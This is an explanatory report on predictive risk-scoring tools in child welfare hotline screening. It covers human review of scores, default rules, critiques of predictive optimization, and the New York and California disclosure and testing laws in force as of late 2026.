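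These remedies still require people who can recognize when a label has distorted the model's scores. Hall and three coauthors (2023) reviewed 15 child welfare modeling studies published up to March 2020 and found that fewer than half had considered ethics, equity or bias, or had involved the people affected in the design. Only a third came from interdisciplinary teams. Developers who never speak to screeners are unlikely to learn about custody disputes until the tool is in use.

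### What a human reviewer needs

Agencies can make a score easier to interpret by stating plainly what it predicts. The Douglas County teams that Eiermann and colleagues studied discussed the score but not the placement rate shown with it. The county could have replaced the number with a short statement: "Of 100 past children with this score, 35 entered foster care within two years. The score does not use anything today's caller said." A low score also needs a warning that the child may not be safe.

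Reviewers need information that the model lacks, because a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs can do little more than repeat its calculation. The useful facts are often recent or hard to code, such as a parent who has just entered treatment or an anonymous caller who repeats last month's complaint. Showing each child's score separately, with the parts of the family history that raised it, would also help a screener see whether an old record is driving the score.

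Screeners need to learn what happened to the families they discussed. They would learn more from reading what the investigator found in the home than from hearing which children were later placed in foster care or referred again, because those outcomes would train them on the same proxy as the model.

They would still learn nothing about the referrals they closed. An agency can reduce this gap by reviewing some cases at random. Without such a sample, it cannot tell how much danger the model misses. ACS has specialists who review about 3,000 investigations a year, all chosen because of their high scores. If it used 300 of those reviews for randomly chosen cases and found serious problems in 15, it could estimate the rate among all cases at 5%, give or take 2.5 points. It would then review 300 fewer high-scoring cases.

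Allegheny requires written reasons from supervisors who close a flagged referral. A more useful record would cover overrides in both directions and separate the reasons developers can act on from those they can't. For example, "The model counted the same incident twice" points to a fault in the data, while "The child is already in custody" means the score may be correct but a visit would achieve nothing. If the agency records the reason before it knows the outcome, it can later check which kinds of reason tend to be sound.

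Agencies can limit a risk score's influence on later decisions by hiding it from the people who make them. An investigator who knows that a child scored 20 may look harder for grounds to remove the child, and the removal would then seem to confirm the score. Allegheny hides the score from investigators and judges. In New York, neither the investigators nor the specialists who do the second review see it, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation. This protection is incomplete, because the specialists can work out that the model selected the case, and they contact the field office if they find gaps in the work.

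### Defaults and discretion

Investigations rose under Allegheny's High-Risk Protocol, which suggests that a default gives the score influence. In the 2022 version of their paper, Rittenhouse and colleagues reported that the racial gap in screening fell by 9.6 percentage points among referrals scoring 19 or 20, which triggered the default, but they found no significant change across all referrals. The later version found an overall reduction, which was again largest among the highest scores.

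Defaults also pass on the label's errors. If the score overstates the danger to a family because its neighbors often report it, the supervisor has to justify leaving the family alone. Letting workers decide freely avoids this, but they may then ignore the score, as they usually did in Douglas County. In the larger Colorado trial, teams were free to disregard the score, yet children in the group with scores had slightly fewer hospital visits related to harm. Those teams had about six people to discuss each referral, while Allegheny sometimes has four screeners on duty for the whole county.

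When an agency doubts the outcome its model was trained to predict, sending high-scoring referrals to another supervisor by default seems safer than investigating them by default. The supervisor would read the file without seeing the score. A family with a misleading record would not automatically get a visit, and a tired screener could not close a dangerous case alone. New York's reviews follow a similar principle later in the process, but no trial has compared the two defaults.

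### The case for not predicting at all

Some critics think that better labels and better reviews would only improve something agencies should not be doing. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examined eight uses of algorithms that predict a person's future in order to make a decision about that person, child maltreatment among them. They raise seven objections:

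- An accurate prediction does not show which action would help.
- The label differs from what the agency cares about.
- The people in the training data differ from those the model will score.
- Some social outcomes are hard to predict with any data.
- Accuracy can differ between groups.
- People cannot effectively contest a prediction about themselves.
- People change their behavior to suit the measure.

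Wang's team argues that these problems are hard to remove by redesigning the tools, and that developers should have to prove a tool is harmless before an agency uses it. The Colorado trial partly addresses the first objection, since it measured what happened to children rather than how accurate the predictions were. It does not address the objection about contesting a score, because a mother in Allegheny who never learns her family's score cannot point out that it is based on an incorrect record.

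*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence that prediction can fail even when overall accuracy looks high. The study examined families at one Midwestern agency that tries to reunite children with their birth parents. A model built on standard questionnaire scores was right 86.4% of the time but identified only 16.7% of the cases in which the family was not reunited. A model built on the topics in caseworkers' notes identified 35.7% of them.

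This is a useful warning about overall accuracy, because a model can score well by predicting reunification for nearly everyone. It is weak evidence against hotline tools, which use different records to predict a different event. The questionnaire dataset also held only 145 families, so the 16.7% could be a single family out of six.

Family advocates object to what the agencies are measuring. Richard Wexler of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform calls the predictions self-fulfilling, according to Defector. If an agency mistakes a family's poverty for neglect, and the family is still poor a year later, the agency may well repeat its mistake and so make the model look accurate. Advocates also dispute that offering services makes a high score harmless. Kiara Harris, a mother in New York, told Defector that she had agreed to services because she feared losing her daughter, and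 that she had hoped for diapers but got unannounced visits.

Many of these critics would spend the money on families' material needs, while others would keep the technology but change its purpose. Aislinn Conrad, a University of Iowa researcher, wants agencies to use AI to connect people with services, keep humans involved in decisions and check regularly for discrimination, according to Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026).

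Supporters of prediction reply that people are biased too. FREOPP makes this point in its advice to states, though it cites no source for its statement that early users of the tools have seen fewer injuries and deaths. Rittenhouse and colleagues give better evidence, citing studies in which doctors were more likely to report suspected abuse if a child was Black and more likely to miss abusive head injuries if a child was white. They note that the studies were more than twenty years old and that a critic had questioned whether the researchers could see everything the doctors saw.

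The reply is a strong argument against the idea that switching off the tool would make screening neutral. Screeners would still have to guess which children were in danger, and outsiders would find those guesses harder to audit than a formula. But the reply does not show that a score is the best way to improve on unaided judgment. A short written history of the family, a second reader or more staff might work just as well, and the Colorado trial did not compare any of these with a score.

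### Disclosure, testing and review rules in late 2026

No broad national law governs these tools in the United States. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) describes states and cities making their own rules, most of them narrow. General civil rights law still applies to child welfare agencies, so families were able to bring disability complaints about Allegheny's tool to the Justice Department.

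The most relevant disclosure rule is New York City's Local Law 35 of 2021, which requires a yearly report on the algorithmic tools that city agencies use. It covers tools that "make or assist in making decisions," according to AGORA's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code*, so an agency cannot avoid reporting by saying a person has the final word. The March 2026 report from the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation lists 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 55 tools a year earlier. Six of the 86 belong to the Administration for Children's Services (ACS).

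The entry for the severe-harm model gives the label, the time window, the data source and who sees the score, so a reader can carry out much of the label-choice procedure from public information. But the entry contains no error rates and no results by race. ACS says that no family appears in both the training and the test data for two other models, but does not say this about the severe-harm model. Such overlap inflated Allegheny's early accuracy figures.

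The law also depends on agencies to report their own tools, which a state comptroller's report noted as a weakness, according to City & State New York (2026). In November 2025 the city council passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills that Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) counts as at least the third attempt to regulate AI in six years. One bill would set citywide standards for fairness testing and independent evaluation, according to the New York City Council (2025). Another, which passed 48–0, would create an office to assess tools before agencies use them, take complaints and order corrections. intro.nyc's bill tracker, *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), still lists that bill as awaiting the mayor's signature. If these rules are in force, they go much further than Local Law 35.

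New York State briefly had a stronger rule on human review. The LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, required state agencies to provide meaningful human review and impact assessments for some automated decisions, but she signed amendments less than two months later, according to Byte Back. In December 2025 Hochul signed S7599, which aimed to make bodies such as local governments disclose their use of AI, as Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) reported. A follow-up bill published by the New York State Senate, A9487, would limit local disclosure to tools for employment decisions, so a county would not have to disclose a tool that scores families.

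A 2023 California law requires a yearly inventory of "high-risk" systems, meaning those that assist or replace human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) surveyed 182 state agencies and lists six systems in use, none for child welfare. The state had failed to report some of these systems the year before, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

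California's inventory lists no child welfare tools, but it covers only state agencies. Counties run child protection there, so a tool like the one in Los Angeles County falls outside it. The law also names areas such as housing, education and criminal justice but not child protection, and each agency decides whether its own system qualifies. In January 2026, state senators amended the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 430* (2026) to address automated systems at local agencies, which could close part of this gap.

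California asks agencies for some details that New York's entries lack, including how they check for bias and how a person can challenge a result. The state's prison department cannot change the automated risk scores it uses, so people who think their score is wrong must appeal to the county that reported their criminal record. An appeal can correct a mistaken input, but it gives people no way to argue that the model predicts the wrong outcome. Neither Local Law 35 nor California's inventory requires an agency to show that the outcome its model predicts is a good measure of the harm it wants to prevent.
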